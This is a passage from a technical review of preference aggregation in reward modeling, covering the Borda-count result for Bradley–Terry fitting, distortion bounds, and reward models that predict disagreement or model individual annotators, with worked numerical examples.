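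Mixed populations generally break this condition, even when everyone has the same order of preference. Suppose half the annotators score A 2 points above B and B 2 points above C, while the other half have no preference and choose at random. Then 69 percent of votes favor A over B, and 69 percent favor B over C. A Bradley–Terry model that matched both shares would predict 83 percent for A over C, but the real share is 74 percent. Pukdee and colleagues show that in such cases training finds the scores whose predicted shares are closest to the real ones, with more weight on pairs that appear more often.

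### Pooled votes and the Borda count

Fitting one reward to people who disagree can change which answer comes first. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove that the fitted scores rank answers by their Borda count, an answer's average share of the vote against the other answers.

The proof starts from the best-fitting scores, where no small change to an answer's score can lower the loss. For each answer, the predicted shares of the vote must therefore add up to the same total as the real shares. If one answer scores higher than another, the model predicts that it wins more than half the votes between the two and does better than the other against every third answer. Its predicted total is higher, so its real total must be higher too. The argument still works if training includes a penalty on large scores.

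Suppose 60 percent of annotators rank three answers A, B, C and the other 40 percent rank them B, C, A:

| Answer | Share against A | Share against B | Share against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.4 | – | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.0 | – | 0.2 |

The reward model ranks B first, although 60 percent of annotators prefer A to B. Its score for B is 0.31 above A's and 1.55 above C's, so it predicts that only 42 percent prefer A to B. If it had been fitted only to votes on A and B, it would have scored A 0.41 above B.

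The theorem requires unlimited data, a model that can score every answer independently, and equally frequent comparisons of every pair. Changing how often pairs are compared can change the ranking even if nobody's preferences change. If the developer collects more than twice as many comparisons of A with B as of each other pair, A moves into first place. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which raising a third answer's share of the sampled answers from 2 to 4 percent reverses the order of the other two.

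The theorem assumes only a fixed probability that a random annotator, on a random occasion, prefers one answer to another. It therefore covers wavering as well as fixed disagreement. The 60 percent could be the share of days on which one person puts safety first. Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a vote but isn't in the reward model's input, including the annotator's identity and mood. If everyone shares one set of underlying scores and wavers exactly as the Bradley–Terry formula predicts, the Borda ranking matches the ranking of those scores, and pooling does no harm.

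### How much people care

Borda count may be a poor guide to what benefits people most. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine an assistant that helps students apply to American colleges. Most of its users come from richer families and would slightly prefer not to read about Pell Grants, which are for low-income students. A few users need this information badly. Including it in every answer would give higher average utility (the average value of an answer to the people who receive it), but the reward model learns to score answers without it higher.

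If a person in a given context always picks the answer worth more to them, no method can always recover the ranking by average utility from comparisons, even with unlimited data. A preference worth 100 points then produces the same vote as one worth a tenth of a point, and asking again under the same conditions would add no information.

In the Bradley–Terry model, annotators choose less consistently when their preferences are weaker, so their votes contain some information about preference strength. With one vote per person, however, this information is hard to extract. Suppose 70 percent of people value A one point more than B, and 30 percent value B five points more than A. B is worth 0.8 points more on average, yet A gets 51.4 percent of the votes. A would get the same share if everyone valued it 0.055 points more than B. If the minority valued B 50 points more than A, A would still get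 51.2 percent. This example is adapted from *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025), which shows under simplifying assumptions that standard training gives the most weight to annotators who are unsure and the least to those who are sure.

Shirali and colleagues apply the same idea to length, the most common cause of disagreement in the preference datasets. In their example, a third of users strongly prefer long summaries, a third strongly prefer short ones, and the rest slightly prefer medium ones. Long and short summaries each have an average reward of 1.33, compared with 1 for medium ones. But medium summaries win 50.3 percent of the votes against each of the others, so the Borda count ranks them first.

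Ratings avoid this problem in theory. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that a model trained to predict each person's utility directly, by minimizing squared error, converges to the average utility across people. Real ratings, though, also depend on each annotator's threshold and use of the scale, as the veterinary harm ratings showed. Comparisons remove those differences but discard much of the information about how strong each preference is.

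Aouad and colleagues show that if people's utilities are distributed symmetrically around the average, most votes go to the answer with the higher average utility. They therefore train the reward model to pick the winner of each vote, ignoring the size of the majority. In simulations with AI personas modeled on real people, this reduced disagreement with the population's average preferences from 12 to 8 percent. Symmetry can hold whether people's preferences are fixed or waver. It seems doubtful for safety, because an answer that slightly helps most users and badly hurts a few has a lopsided distribution of utilities.

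### Asking again, allowing ties and offering three answers

Other kinds of questions can recover some of the missing information. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, study anonymous votes in which annotators must choose A or B. They prove that such votes reveal only the overall split. Here are four populations that would all give A 60 percent of the votes:

| Population | Same person repeats their answer | Say they have no preference, if allowed |
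|---|---|---|
| Everyone chooses A 60% of the time | 52% | 0% |
| 60% always choose A and 40% always choose B | 100% | 0% |
| 20% always choose A and 80% have no preference | 60% | 80% |
| Half choose A 80% of the time and half choose it 40% of the time | 60% | 0% |

Repeating the question separates the first two populations but not the last two, which differ only in how many people have no preference. Offering a "no preference" option separates the last two. Saravanan and colleagues prove that a developer needs both methods to measure lasting disagreement and missing preferences.

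Their theorem allows for both fixed and wavering preferences, but it assumes that a person's second answer doesn't depend on remembering the first. It also assumes that people without a preference will say so when they can and choose at random when they can't. Ghafouri and colleagues' examples give some reason to doubt this second assumption, since people may enter a confident rating for a routine greeting.

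Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, use repeats to measure strength. If annotators follow the Bradley–Terry formula, someone who picks A 73 percent of the time has a gap of 1, and someone who picks it 99 percent of the time has a gap of 4.6. One of their methods rests on this identity:

ln(p/(1 − p)) = (p − q) + (p² − q²)/2 + (p³ − q³)/3 + …

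Here p is the person's probability of choosing A, and q is 1 − p. The probability of choosing A twice in a row is p², so a developer can estimate each term from runs of identical answers. The first choice of A adds 1, a second in a row adds 1/2, a third adds 1/3, and so on.

Stopping after a few repeats leaves an error, but the error shrinks quickly with each added repeat. Aiyer and Shao prove that the number of repeats needed per person grows only with the logarithm of 1/Δ, where Δ is the smallest difference in average utility that the developer wants to detect, so making Δ ten times smaller adds a fixed number of repeats. They also prove that no method can do fundamentally better, because two populations can produce every pattern of a few answers equally often and still differ in average utility. A developer can keep the average number of repeats per person from growing as Δ shrinks by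 randomly varying the number, and in one of their simulations the average stayed between 1 and 2.24. The number of people needed still grows roughly with 1/Δ².

These results depend entirely on annotators wavering as the Bradley–Terry model describes, with less consistent answers when they care less about the choice. An annotator who remembers their first answer and repeats it will seem to care more than they do. Wavering on a borderline case also doesn't have to mean indifference. Someone may be torn about whether a text is harmful because they take the question seriously, while someone else always picks the shorter answer without caring much. Annotators in existing datasets also rarely answer the same question twice. Aiyer and Shao point out that the January 2024 dataset from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare AI models, had 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, fewer than three per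 user.

Several different comparisons from one person help less directly. Shirali and colleagues show that pairing each comparison with another by the same annotator allows an approximate correction for differences between people. They study methods that train the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. If every type of annotator labels every pair, one such method finds the policy with the highest average reward, but it can use only the pairs on which all types agree. Shirali and colleagues prove that no method of this kind can learn correctly from pairs on which the types disagree.

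Three-way choices reveal which preferences tend to occur in the same people. Suppose A and B are two differently worded refusals and C answers the question. In the first population, half the people prefer both refusals to C, the other half prefer C to both, and each half is evenly split between A and B. In the second, all six possible rankings are equally common. Every pairwise comparison splits 50/50 in both populations. But if people pick the best of the three, C gets half the votes in the first population and a third in the second.

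*Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the utilities of answers follow a joint normal distribution, their correlations can be recovered from choices among three answers but not from pairwise choices. The model treats each vote as an independent draw, so it can't distinguish differences between people from one person's changes of mind. A normal distribution also fits gradual variation in preferences better than a split into two opposed camps. Developers may already have suitable data, because annotators for the Community Alignment dataset picked the best of four answers.

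### How far average welfare can fall

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate how much average utility a training method can lose. In their model, each answer has a utility between 0 and 1 for each person. People choose between two answers by the Bradley–Terry formula, with log-odds equal to k times the difference in utility. With k = 5, a person picks an answer worth 1 over an answer worth 0 99.3 percent of the time. A method's distortion is the best achievable average utility divided by the method's average utility, for the population where this ratio is largest.

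If each person provides one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below:

(k/2) × (1 + exp(−k))/(1 − exp(−k))

With k = 5 this is 2.5, so a developer can't be sure of getting more than about 39 percent of the best average utility. For example, suppose 9.2 percent of people value one special answer at 1 and everything else at 0, while the other 90.8 percent value the special answer at 0 and everything else at 0.04. The special answer's average utility is 0.092, about 2.5 times that of any other answer. Yet votes on every pair of answers split 50/50, because the majority's many weak preferences balance the minority's few strong ones. No number of single votes would therefore be enough to identify the special answer.

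Collecting several votes from each person might expose the pattern. But Gölz and colleagues prove that the same limit applies to any method that rarely chooses an answer that would lose a majority vote against every other answer. RLHF has this property, as do most voting rules that people consider reasonable.

For k = 5, RLHF's distortion is provably at most 6.4 if the tuned model may move as far as it likes from the starting model. In practice developers limit this movement, and then the distortion can be much larger, growing exponentially with k. Suppose 97 percent of people value C at 1, A at 0.2 and B at 0, while 3 percent value B at 1 and the others at 0. If nearly all the comparisons are against C, B wins 3.6 percent of its comparisons and A wins 3.2 percent, so the reward model scores B above A. This does no harm if the tuned model can give C. But if the starting model almost never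 gives C, and tuning can't change that, the tuned model will favor B, whose average utility is 0.03, over A, whose average utility is 0.19.

Gölz and colleagues also study Nash learning from human feedback, which replaces the single reward with a search for a mix of answers that gets at least half the votes against any other mix the model is allowed to produce. In the earlier example with three rankings, it would choose A, which wins 60 percent of the votes against B and against C. Its distortion never exceeds the value given by the formula above, even with a limit on movement from the starting model. This is the best guarantee any method can offer from one comparison per person.

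All these upper limits rely on people wavering more when they care less. As preferences become fixed, k grows without bound and the guarantees disappear. With completely fixed preferences, the Borda rule can lose almost all the available utility. *Optimized Distortion in Linear Social Choice* (2025) instead assumes that utility is a weighted sum of an answer's features. Its limits depend on the number of features rather than the number of possible answers, which is enormous for a language model. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) extends the approach to groups within a population.

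These are worst cases built to make methods fail, so they don't show how much welfare ordinary training loses. Shirali and colleagues found a milder discrepancy in Pew Research Center survey data. Among 5,101 Americans asked how likely they were to consider an electric car, the estimated Borda winner was the third of four options, but the fourth had the highest estimated average reward. A modest change in how often each option appeared in comparisons changed the Borda winner.

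### Choosing a voting rule

Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues argue in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) that developers should use social choice theory, the study of how groups make decisions, to decide who gives feedback, what kind they give and how to combine it. The Borda theorem strengthens their case, because it implies that a developer who pools comparisons is already using a voting rule, whether or not anyone chose it.

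No rule is best in every respect. In the example with three rankings, A is the majority's favorite but the last choice of 40 percent, while B is nobody's last choice. If the majority only slightly prefers A, B may well be the better answer. Lambert's *Lecture 8* cites the economist Kenneth Arrow's theorem that no method of combining rankings of three or more options can meet a short list of fairness conditions. One condition is that the group's order of A and B should depend only on how people rank A and B. The Borda rule violates this condition because it puts B ahead of A in the example, but without C, A would beat B by 60 to 40.

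The Borda rule can also give people a reason to misreport their preferences. If the 60 percent who rank A, B, C claim to prefer C to B, B's average share falls from 0.7 to 0.4, and A wins with 0.6. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that annotators could influence a reward model this way. Paid annotators may have little reason to do so, but users who rate answers on a political subject might have more.

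Shirali and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, weighted averages are the only way of combining people's rewards that gives a consistent ranking from comparison data. For example, a developer can't use such data to maximize the reward of the worst-off person, because adding ten points to all of one person's rewards changes none of their choices but can change who counts as worst off. Averaging still requires a common scale, so it may not be more neutral than voting. If the scale comes from Bradley–Terry choices, a person who chooses more consistently counts for more, which is hard to justify as fair.

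The analogy with voting fits annotators who have fixed, differing preferences better than annotators who are unsure. If they disagree because a text is borderline or the guidelines are unclear, they aren't voting for rival outcomes, and a clearer question may help more than a better rule for combining their answers. Crowd workers also aren't an electorate unless someone has chosen them to represent the people affected. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), a survey of this research, cautions that classical voting theory misses distinctive features of alignment. One difference is that a reward model must score answers that nobody has compared.

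### The case for a single reward

A single reward works best when people disagree mildly. For small gaps in utility, the Bradley–Terry curve is nearly a straight line, so the share of votes is close to 1/2 plus a quarter of the average gap. Pooled votes therefore measure average utility fairly well, even without knowing who cast them. A gap of 1 gives a share of 0.73, close to the straight line's 0.75. With k = 1, Gölz and colleagues' limit for the Borda rule guarantees at least 85 percent of the best average utility, provided the tuned model can move freely from the starting model. With k = 5, the guarantee is only 16 percent.

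Siththaranjan and colleagues give another favorable condition. The learned ranking matches average utility if people's departures from the average are independent from one answer to the next and follow the same distribution for every answer. This describes random wavering well, but not lasting differences in criteria, because someone who dislikes one long answer will probably dislike the next one too.

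A developer who fits one reward to everyone doesn't have to record who gave each label or collect several votes on each pair, so a budget for 10,000 comparisons can cover 10,000 pairs instead of 1,000 pairs with ten votes each. Shirali and colleagues note that training a separate reward model for each person would require significantly more training and storage. An AI system also often doesn't know who its user is, and a developer may want everyone to get the same answer about facts and safety rules.

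Giving less weight to strong preferences can also be an advantage. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that serving the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. A method that maximized average utility would let a small group outweigh everyone else if its members cared enough. Pooled voting counts each comparison as one vote, however strongly the annotator feels.

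## Experiments with reward models that predict a spread of judgments

A reward model could in principle predict both how good people will find an answer on average and how much they will disagree about it. Standard reward models don't predict the disagreement, even when the training data contain every annotator's vote.

### Equally confident about agreed and disputed pairs

Zhang and colleagues, who identified the diverging preferences in MultiPref and HelpSteer2, also trained reward models on both datasets. They started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open language model, and tested each reward model on 500 held-out pairs. For each pair, they recorded the probability the reward model assigned to the answer it scored higher.

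On MultiPref, a Bradley–Terry model trained on majority labels gave an average probability of 0.786 on pairs where no annotator rejected the majority's choice, and 0.798 on pairs with diverging preferences. Training on every vote lowered these averages to 0.669 and 0.663 but made the model no better at distinguishing the two kinds of pair.

This result need not conflict with the fitting formula, which applies to pairs that the model can fit individually. Under the formula, the best predicted probability for a pair equals its share of votes, so a pair that splits three to one should get 0.75 and a unanimous pair nearly 1. On a new pair, the model has to predict from the text whether people will disagree. Suppose that, in a group of pairs the model can't tell apart, half are unanimous for the longer answer and half favor the longer answer three to one. Its best prediction for every pair is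 0.875 if it is trained on all the votes and nearly 1 if it is trained on majority labels. Using all the votes would thus lower its confidence without separating the two kinds of pair, as happened on MultiPref.

The models' confidence did reflect ties. On pairs that most annotators called a tie, average confidence was 0.66 with majority labels and 0.58 with all votes. Two similar answers naturally get similar scores, but it is probably harder for a model to learn that two very different answers deserve equal scores because each appeals to different people.

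### Soft labels and margins

Training on every vote is equivalent to training on soft labels, so the MultiPref result is evidence against using soft labels to detect disagreement. Soft labels may still improve a reward model in other ways. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared soft and hard labels using Llama models of three sizes, testing accuracy on RewardBench, where each pair has a designated better answer, and on PPE, a set of human preferences.

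Soft labels made the largest model (eight billion parameters) more accurate in all four comparisons, by 0.4 to 3.6 percentage points. For the smallest model (one billion), hard labels did better in five of eight comparisons and soft labels in two. Soft labels reduced overconfidence more reliably than they improved accuracy. After training on MultiPref, the largest model had an average loss on PPE of 0.66 with soft labels and 0.91 with hard ones. Predicting 50 percent every time would give a loss of 0.69, which is better than the hard-label model's.

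Fang and colleagues counted a tie as half a vote for each answer and discarded every pair with an even split, so their models never trained on the most contested pairs. They also gave "slightly better" and "clearly better" the same weight. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (2024) kept the grades and found that finer grades gave higher accuracy than a binary choice. Its theory requires annotators' grades to average out to the true probability that people prefer an answer, which may not hold if annotators differ in how large a gap they call "slight".

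Another approach keeps the hard label but adds a margin to the loss. Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Binary*, used this loss for a pair in which an annotator chose A:

loss = −ln σ(rA − rB − m)

Here σ is the S-shaped curve from the Bradley–Terry model. The margin m runs from 0 for an evenly split pair to 1 for a unanimous one, and a nine-to-one split gives 0.8. If both answers have the same score, the loss is 0.69 for the evenly split pair and 1.31 for the unanimous pair, so training pushes the scores apart harder when annotators agree. But widening the gap always lowers the loss even for a split pair, as with any hard label.

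The votes used for the margin came from a language model, which judged each pair ten times. Padmakumar and colleagues then asked three people to guess how many people out of ten would prefer each answer in 150 test pairs. The correlation between the reward model's predictions and these guesses rose from 0.57 to 0.63 for the 106 pairs whose prompts had several correct answers, and stayed at 0.80 for the other 44. The gain is small for a sample of 106 pairs, and the test measures agreement with three people's guesses about public opinion rather than with actual votes.

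### Predicting a mean and a variance

Siththaranjan and colleagues, who proved the Borda theorem, proposed giving each answer a mean μ and a standard deviation s in place of a single score. Their model treats a judgment of the answer as a random draw from a normal distribution with that mean and spread. The probability that A wins is:

P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μA − μB)/√(sA² + sB²))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If A's mean is 1 point higher and both standard deviations are 1, A wins 76 percent of the time. If B's standard deviation rises to 3 and the means stay the same, A wins only 62 percent of the time. Training adjusts both means and both standard deviations to make the recorded votes as probable as possible. In a second version, the model predicts a probability for each of several fixed scores, which allows a distribution with two peaks.

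With only votes for A or B, this model can't tell two interchangeable answers from two that divide people sharply, because both produce an even split. Zhang and colleagues therefore also used the strength of each preference. In their version, a difference of less than 0.5 between two draws counts as a tie, a difference from 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference, and anything larger as a strong one. For two answers with equal means and independent draws, the model predicts:

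| Standard deviation of each answer | Tie | Slight preference, each way | Strong preference, each way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 76% | 12% | less than 0.1% |
| 2 | 14% | 13% | 30% |

Training brings these predicted shares as close as possible to the annotators' actual shares. Zhang and colleagues also allowed the two draws to be correlated, since someone who likes one answer will probably like a similar one. They made the correlation ρ proportional to the share of annotators who called the pair a tie, and subtracted 2ρsAsB from the variance of the difference between the draws. After training, a pair counts as likely to be disputed if the gap between its means is small compared with the predicted spreads.

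For HelpSteer2, which has a separate rating for each answer, they also trained a classifier to predict what share of annotators will give each rating from 1 to 5. An answer's divisiveness score is the predicted share of 1s multiplied by the predicted share of 5s. An answer with 30 percent at each end scores 0.09, and one with 5 percent at each end scores 0.0025.

### How well the models detect disputed pairs

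Zhang and colleagues measured how well a model detects disagreement by the probability that it ranks a random pair with strongly diverging preferences as more disputed than a random pair without them. Guessing gives 0.5. For models that give each response a single score, they treated a small gap between the two scores as a sign of disagreement.

| Reward model | MultiPref accuracy | MultiPref detection | HelpSteer2 accuracy | HelpSteer2 detection |
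|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, majority labels | 0.663 | 0.458 | 0.683 | 0.482 |
| Bradley–Terry, all votes | 0.648 | 0.438 | 0.678 | 0.489 |
| Mean and variance, original loss | 0.533 | 0.549 | 0.574 | 0.573 |
| Mean and variance, with preference strength | 0.664 | 0.615 | 0.684 | 0.582 |
| Classifier over five ratings | – | – | 0.659 | 0.648 |

All the single-score models detected disputes slightly worse than chance. Two larger public reward models did no better on MultiPref, where Skywork scored 0.494 and Nemotron 0.400. Ties may explain the figures below 0.5. If tied pairs were counted as undisputed, a small score gap would mostly have picked out ties instead of disputes.

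The new models' detection scores of 0.58 to 0.65 are an improvement but still low. If 15 percent of pairs are strongly disputed, as in HelpSteer2, a developer might flag the 15 percent that look most disputed. With a detection score of 0.65, and assuming the model's scores for disputed and undisputed pairs follow normal curves of equal width, only about 27 percent of the flagged pairs would be disputed, and the developer would miss nearly three-quarters of the disputed pairs. Some of these misses are unavoidable, because whether three to five annotators split depends partly on who they are.

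The better version of the mean-and-variance model differs from the original in its correlation, its use of preference strength and its loss, so the comparison doesn't show which change helped. The original did better in Siththaranjan and colleagues' own experiments, where it was about as accurate as a standard reward model. Its accuracy of 0.533 on MultiPref may therefore reflect this dataset or training setup more than the method.

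### What anchors add

Fang and colleagues prove that comparisons alone can't determine the scale of a mean-and-variance model. Multiplying every mean and every standard deviation by ten leaves all the predicted probabilities unchanged. If A gets 60 percent of the votes against B, A's mean could be 0.36 higher than B's with both standard deviations at 1, or 3.6 higher with both at 10.

A developer could still learn which answers are more contested than others despite a common scale factor. But most answers in preference data are compared with only a few alternatives, and a single vote share can't determine two means and two standard deviations, so the model has to rely on patterns across similar texts. Zhang and colleagues' bands already help with the scale, since a tie always means a difference below 0.5. Fang and colleagues had discarded this information when they merged slight and clear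 preferences.

They instead add two anchors, which are yes/no labels for whether a single answer is above a low quality cut-off and above a high one. Suppose the cut-offs are −1 and 1. If 84 percent of judgments place an answer above the low cut-off and 16 percent place it above the high one, its mean is 0 and its standard deviation is 1. If the shares are 69 and 31 percent, the mean is still 0 but the standard deviation is 2. In general, with cut-offs τ1 and τ2:

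s = (τ2 − τ1)/(z1 − z2)

where z1 and z2 are the values at which Φ gives the two shares. In a simulation with known spreads, this allowed the model to recover both the means and the standard deviations.

In the experiments on real data, Fang and colleagues used an existing reward model or a language model, rather than people, to produce the anchor labels. They scored each answer and placed the cut-offs at the 25th and 75th percentiles. Each answer had only one score from a given source, so there was no disagreement to observe. The variance fitted to these labels could just reflect how hard it is to predict that score from the text. Human anchor labels, however, would bring back the differences in annotators' thresholds that comparisons remove.

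For the largest model trained on MultiPref, anchors raised accuracy on RewardBench from 78.3 percent to between 80.7 and 83.1 percent, depending on where the anchors came from. For the same model trained on HelpSteer2, accuracy was 88.2 percent without anchors and 87.6 to 88.8 percent with them. On PPE, the changes ranged from a loss of 0.4 points to a gain of 1.4.

Some of the gain may come from copying a stronger model. The reward model that supplied one set of anchors scored 93.1 percent on RewardBench, higher than any model trained with its labels. Copying can't explain all of the gain, because the largest MultiPref model outperformed DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the language model that supplied another set of anchors, by 83.1 to 81.7 percent. A fairer test would give a single-score model the same extra labels. Fang and colleagues measured accuracy and calibration, but not whether the predicted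 variance matched disagreement among annotators.

### Several peaks and several reward models

A normal distribution has one peak, so it describes two opposed groups poorly. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) avoids choosing the distribution's shape in advance. Its model starts from a random number and refines it in ten steps into a possible reward for the answer. Repeating this gives 32 rewards, which can form any pattern, including two clusters.

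Wang and colleagues compared these samples with the individual HelpSteer2 ratings, which run from 0 to 4. For helpfulness, ratings would have to move an average of 0.80 points to turn the predicted distribution into the actual one. The figure was 1.03 points for a baseline that predicted the dataset's overall distribution for every answer. For correctness, the model also did better than the baseline on this measure, but slightly worse on two others.

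The model predicted several peaks for 55.5 percent of answers whose helpfulness ratings differed by at least two points, and for 37.6 percent of answers whose ratings were closer together. Using several peaks to detect disagreement would score about 0.59 on Zhang and colleagues' detection measure, though for single answers rather than pairs.

In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) represent disagreement with a weighted set of complete reward models. If 60 percent of annotators prefer A to B, models with 60 percent of the total weight should score A higher. A few models can come fairly close to matching the annotators' split. If each of k models copied the preferences of one randomly chosen annotator, the average squared error would be at most 1/(4k). With ten models, the predicted share would typically be off by no more than 16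 percentage points.

Halpern and colleagues' method doesn't require knowing who cast each vote. They train reward models in sequence, each on the error left by the earlier ones. The combined models predicted vote shares better than the best possible single reward function, but this is an easy standard to beat. When votes on a pair split 60/40, a single function that always picks a winner predicts 100 percent and has a squared error of 0.16, while a constant prediction of 50 percent has an error of 0.01. They also acknowledge that infinitely many mixtures of people could produce the same vote shares, so the individual reward models need not match any real group's views.

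### Using the predicted spread

A developer can collect more labels for uncertain pairs or leave them out of training. When Wang and colleagues excluded the 30 percent of comparisons for which their model's predictions were least certain, its accuracy on the remaining comparisons in the RMB benchmark rose from 80.8 to 88.1 percent for helpfulness and from 74.0 to 78.5 percent for harmlessness. Developers using a single-score model can also exclude the pairs with the closest scores, so these gains don't by themselves show that predicting a spread is worthwhile. Excluding uncertain pairs from training would also remove examples of the contested requests that a developer may most need to settle.

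Another option is for the AI system to ask the user what they meant. Zhang and colleagues used their classifier to find divisive prompts in WildBench, a benchmark of real user requests, and read the 50 that it ranked highest. For 21 prompts, some AI models complied and others refused. Eight were underspecified. A clarifying question would suit those eight, but it probably wouldn't settle whether to refuse the other 21. The classifier's score alone doesn't distinguish between these two kinds of prompt.

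A more cautious approach is to rank answers by a low quantile of the predicted distribution instead of its mean. For a normal distribution, the 0.01 quantile is μ − 2.33s, which only about one judgment in a hundred falls below. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a model into giving a harmful answer. They trained on data in which some annotators had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, then counted how often the reward model preferred the harmful answer to a safe one:

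| Reward model | Prefers the harmful answer | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Single score | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and variance, ranked by mean | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and variance, 0.01 quantile | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical, ranked by mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, 0.01 quantile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The low quantile helped because jailbroken answers scored well for helpfulness and badly for harmlessness, which gave them a wide spread. But it also penalizes answers that people disagree about harmlessly. Suppose a daring poem has a mean score of 2 and a standard deviation of 1.5, and a bland one has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.2. The daring poem scores −1.5 at the 0.01 quantile, and the bland one scores 0.5. A developer could reduce this problem by using the low quantile only for requests where a bad answer would be dangerous.

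### Whether the final language model improves

Neither Zhang and colleagues nor Siththaranjan and colleagues trained a language model with the reward models they tested. Both 2026 studies did, and both report improvements.

Fang and colleagues used their reward models to tune a small Llama model with reinforcement learning, then scored its answers with UltraRM-13b, a larger public reward model. The reward models with anchors gave the best results. Results from the hard-label model and the mean-and-variance model without anchors deteriorated quickly during tuning, as the language model learned to exploit the reward models' mistakes. Results from the soft-label Bradley–Terry model did not deteriorate this way, which suggests that some of the benefit does not depend on predicting a variance.

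They also had the reward models pick the best of up to 64 answers, and choosing by lower quantiles led to answers that UltraRM scored higher. Wang and colleagues found a much smaller benefit from caution in a similar test, where subtracting 0.4 standard deviations from the mean improved their model's choices by less than 0.4 percentage points in every setting.

Wang and colleagues tuned an eight-billion-parameter model that initially scored 59.4 on MT-Bench, a test of conversation. Tuning it with the diffusion reward model raised the score to 74.8, compared with 73.6 and 71.5 for two single-score reward models. On the harder Arena-Hard v2, the three tuned models scored 2.0, 1.3 and 1.0, in the same order. The differences are small, and if the tuning used the average of the sampled rewards, the method's standard setting, they came from a better average rather than from the spread.

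All these results come from automated scorers that measured general quality. Neither study asked people with opposing preferences whether the tuned model served them better. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) warns that methods designed for diverse preferences can still reduce several acceptable answers to one target. That could happen here, since tuning on a mean or a quantile again gives each answer a single number.

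### What a predicted variance measures

Borderline cases, opposed values and careless labels can all split annotators' votes, and the models learn from the split. Siththaranjan and colleagues deliberately use "hidden context" to cover all three. In their experiment with a mean-and-variance model, differences between answers' means accounted for 89 percent of the total variance in the helpfulness data and 77 percent in the harmlessness data, but only 53 percent when they combined the two. The rest was predicted spread, which grew in the combined data because the two groups of labels came from different instructions, and this could happen even without any difference in annotators' values.

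Predicted spread can also come from the reward model's limited ability to judge answers. Wang and colleagues' model chose the best answer to mathematics problems 50.8 percent of the time, and 57.0 percent after they excluded the 30 percent of cases where it was least certain. These problems have correct answers, so the model's uncertainty presumably reflects difficulty in recognizing them rather than differences in people's preferences.

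A distribution with many ties and slight preferences suggests a close call, while one with strong preferences in both directions suggests opposed views or different readings of the task. But annotators can also express a strong preference because they misread an answer. Removing unreliable annotators beforehand would not be straightforward. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) found no separate group of bad annotators in PluriHarms, because inconsistency varied continuously across annotators.

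Researchers could find out what a model's predicted variance measures by having the same people judge pairs of responses twice, some with high predicted variance and some with low. If people often reversed their judgments on the high-variance pairs, the model would mostly be detecting borderline cases or carelessness, but if they kept their judgments and still disagreed with each other, it would be detecting lasting differences between people.

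## Experiments with models of individual annotators and groups

A developer can see from a predicted spread of judgments that people will probably disagree about an answer, but not who will object to it. Other researchers have modeled individual annotators or groups, which lets a developer decide later whose judgments should count.

### One output for each annotator

In *Dealing with Disagreements*, Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021) trained a model to predict each annotator's label separately. They used 27,665 posts from the social network Gab, each labeled as hate speech or not by at least three of 18 annotators. A shared language model turned each post into a list of numbers, and 18 small output layers each turned those numbers into one annotator's predicted label. The language model learned from everyone's labels, while each output layer learned only from its own annotator's.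 To get a single label for a post, the researchers took the majority of the 18 predictions.

A model's F1 score is high only if it finds most of the hateful posts and wrongly flags few others. At predicting the majority's answer, the model with 18 outputs had an F1 score of 59.5, compared with 57.3 for a model trained on majority labels. It took about 22 minutes to train, and the majority-label model took about 21. Eighteen separate models scored only 53.5, presumably because each learned from one person's labels alone, and they took 158 minutes to train.

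Real annotators tended to disagree more on posts where the 18 predictions varied more. But a model trained directly to predict disagreement did about as well, so a developer who only wants to find disputed posts doesn't need to model individuals. The paper doesn't test whether each output predicts its own annotator better than the majority-label model does. A positive result would be the most direct evidence that the outputs capture individual views.

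### A jury of simulated annotators

*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) describes a method that lets a developer choose whose judgments count. The training data contains 107,620 comments. Five people from a pool of 17,280 rated each comment from 0 (not toxic) to 4 (extremely toxic). A model trained on these ratings predicts an annotator's rating from the comment's text, the annotator's identity and the annotator's groups, such as gender, race and political affiliation.

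The developer specifies the makeup of a twelve-person jury, for example six women and six men. The program draws many juries with this makeup, predicts each juror's rating, averages the ratings within each jury and returns the median of these averages. Suppose a comment is removed as toxic if the result is above 1, and members of one group would rate it 0.8 on average while members of another would rate it 1.4. If the jury has nine members from the first group and three from the second, the average is 0.95 and the comment stays up, but with seven and five the average is 1.05 and it is removed. The program can also search for the smallest change in the jury's makeup that would reverse a verdict.

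A standard model with one prediction per comment missed individual annotators' ratings by 0.90 points on average. A model given the annotators' groups missed by 0.81, and one also given their identities missed by 0.61. Some of the gain may come from learning how strict each person is. Gordon and colleagues cite an earlier finding that adjusting a toxicity model's predictions by a fixed amount for each annotator makes it much better at predicting individual ratings, but they don't compare their own model with this correction.

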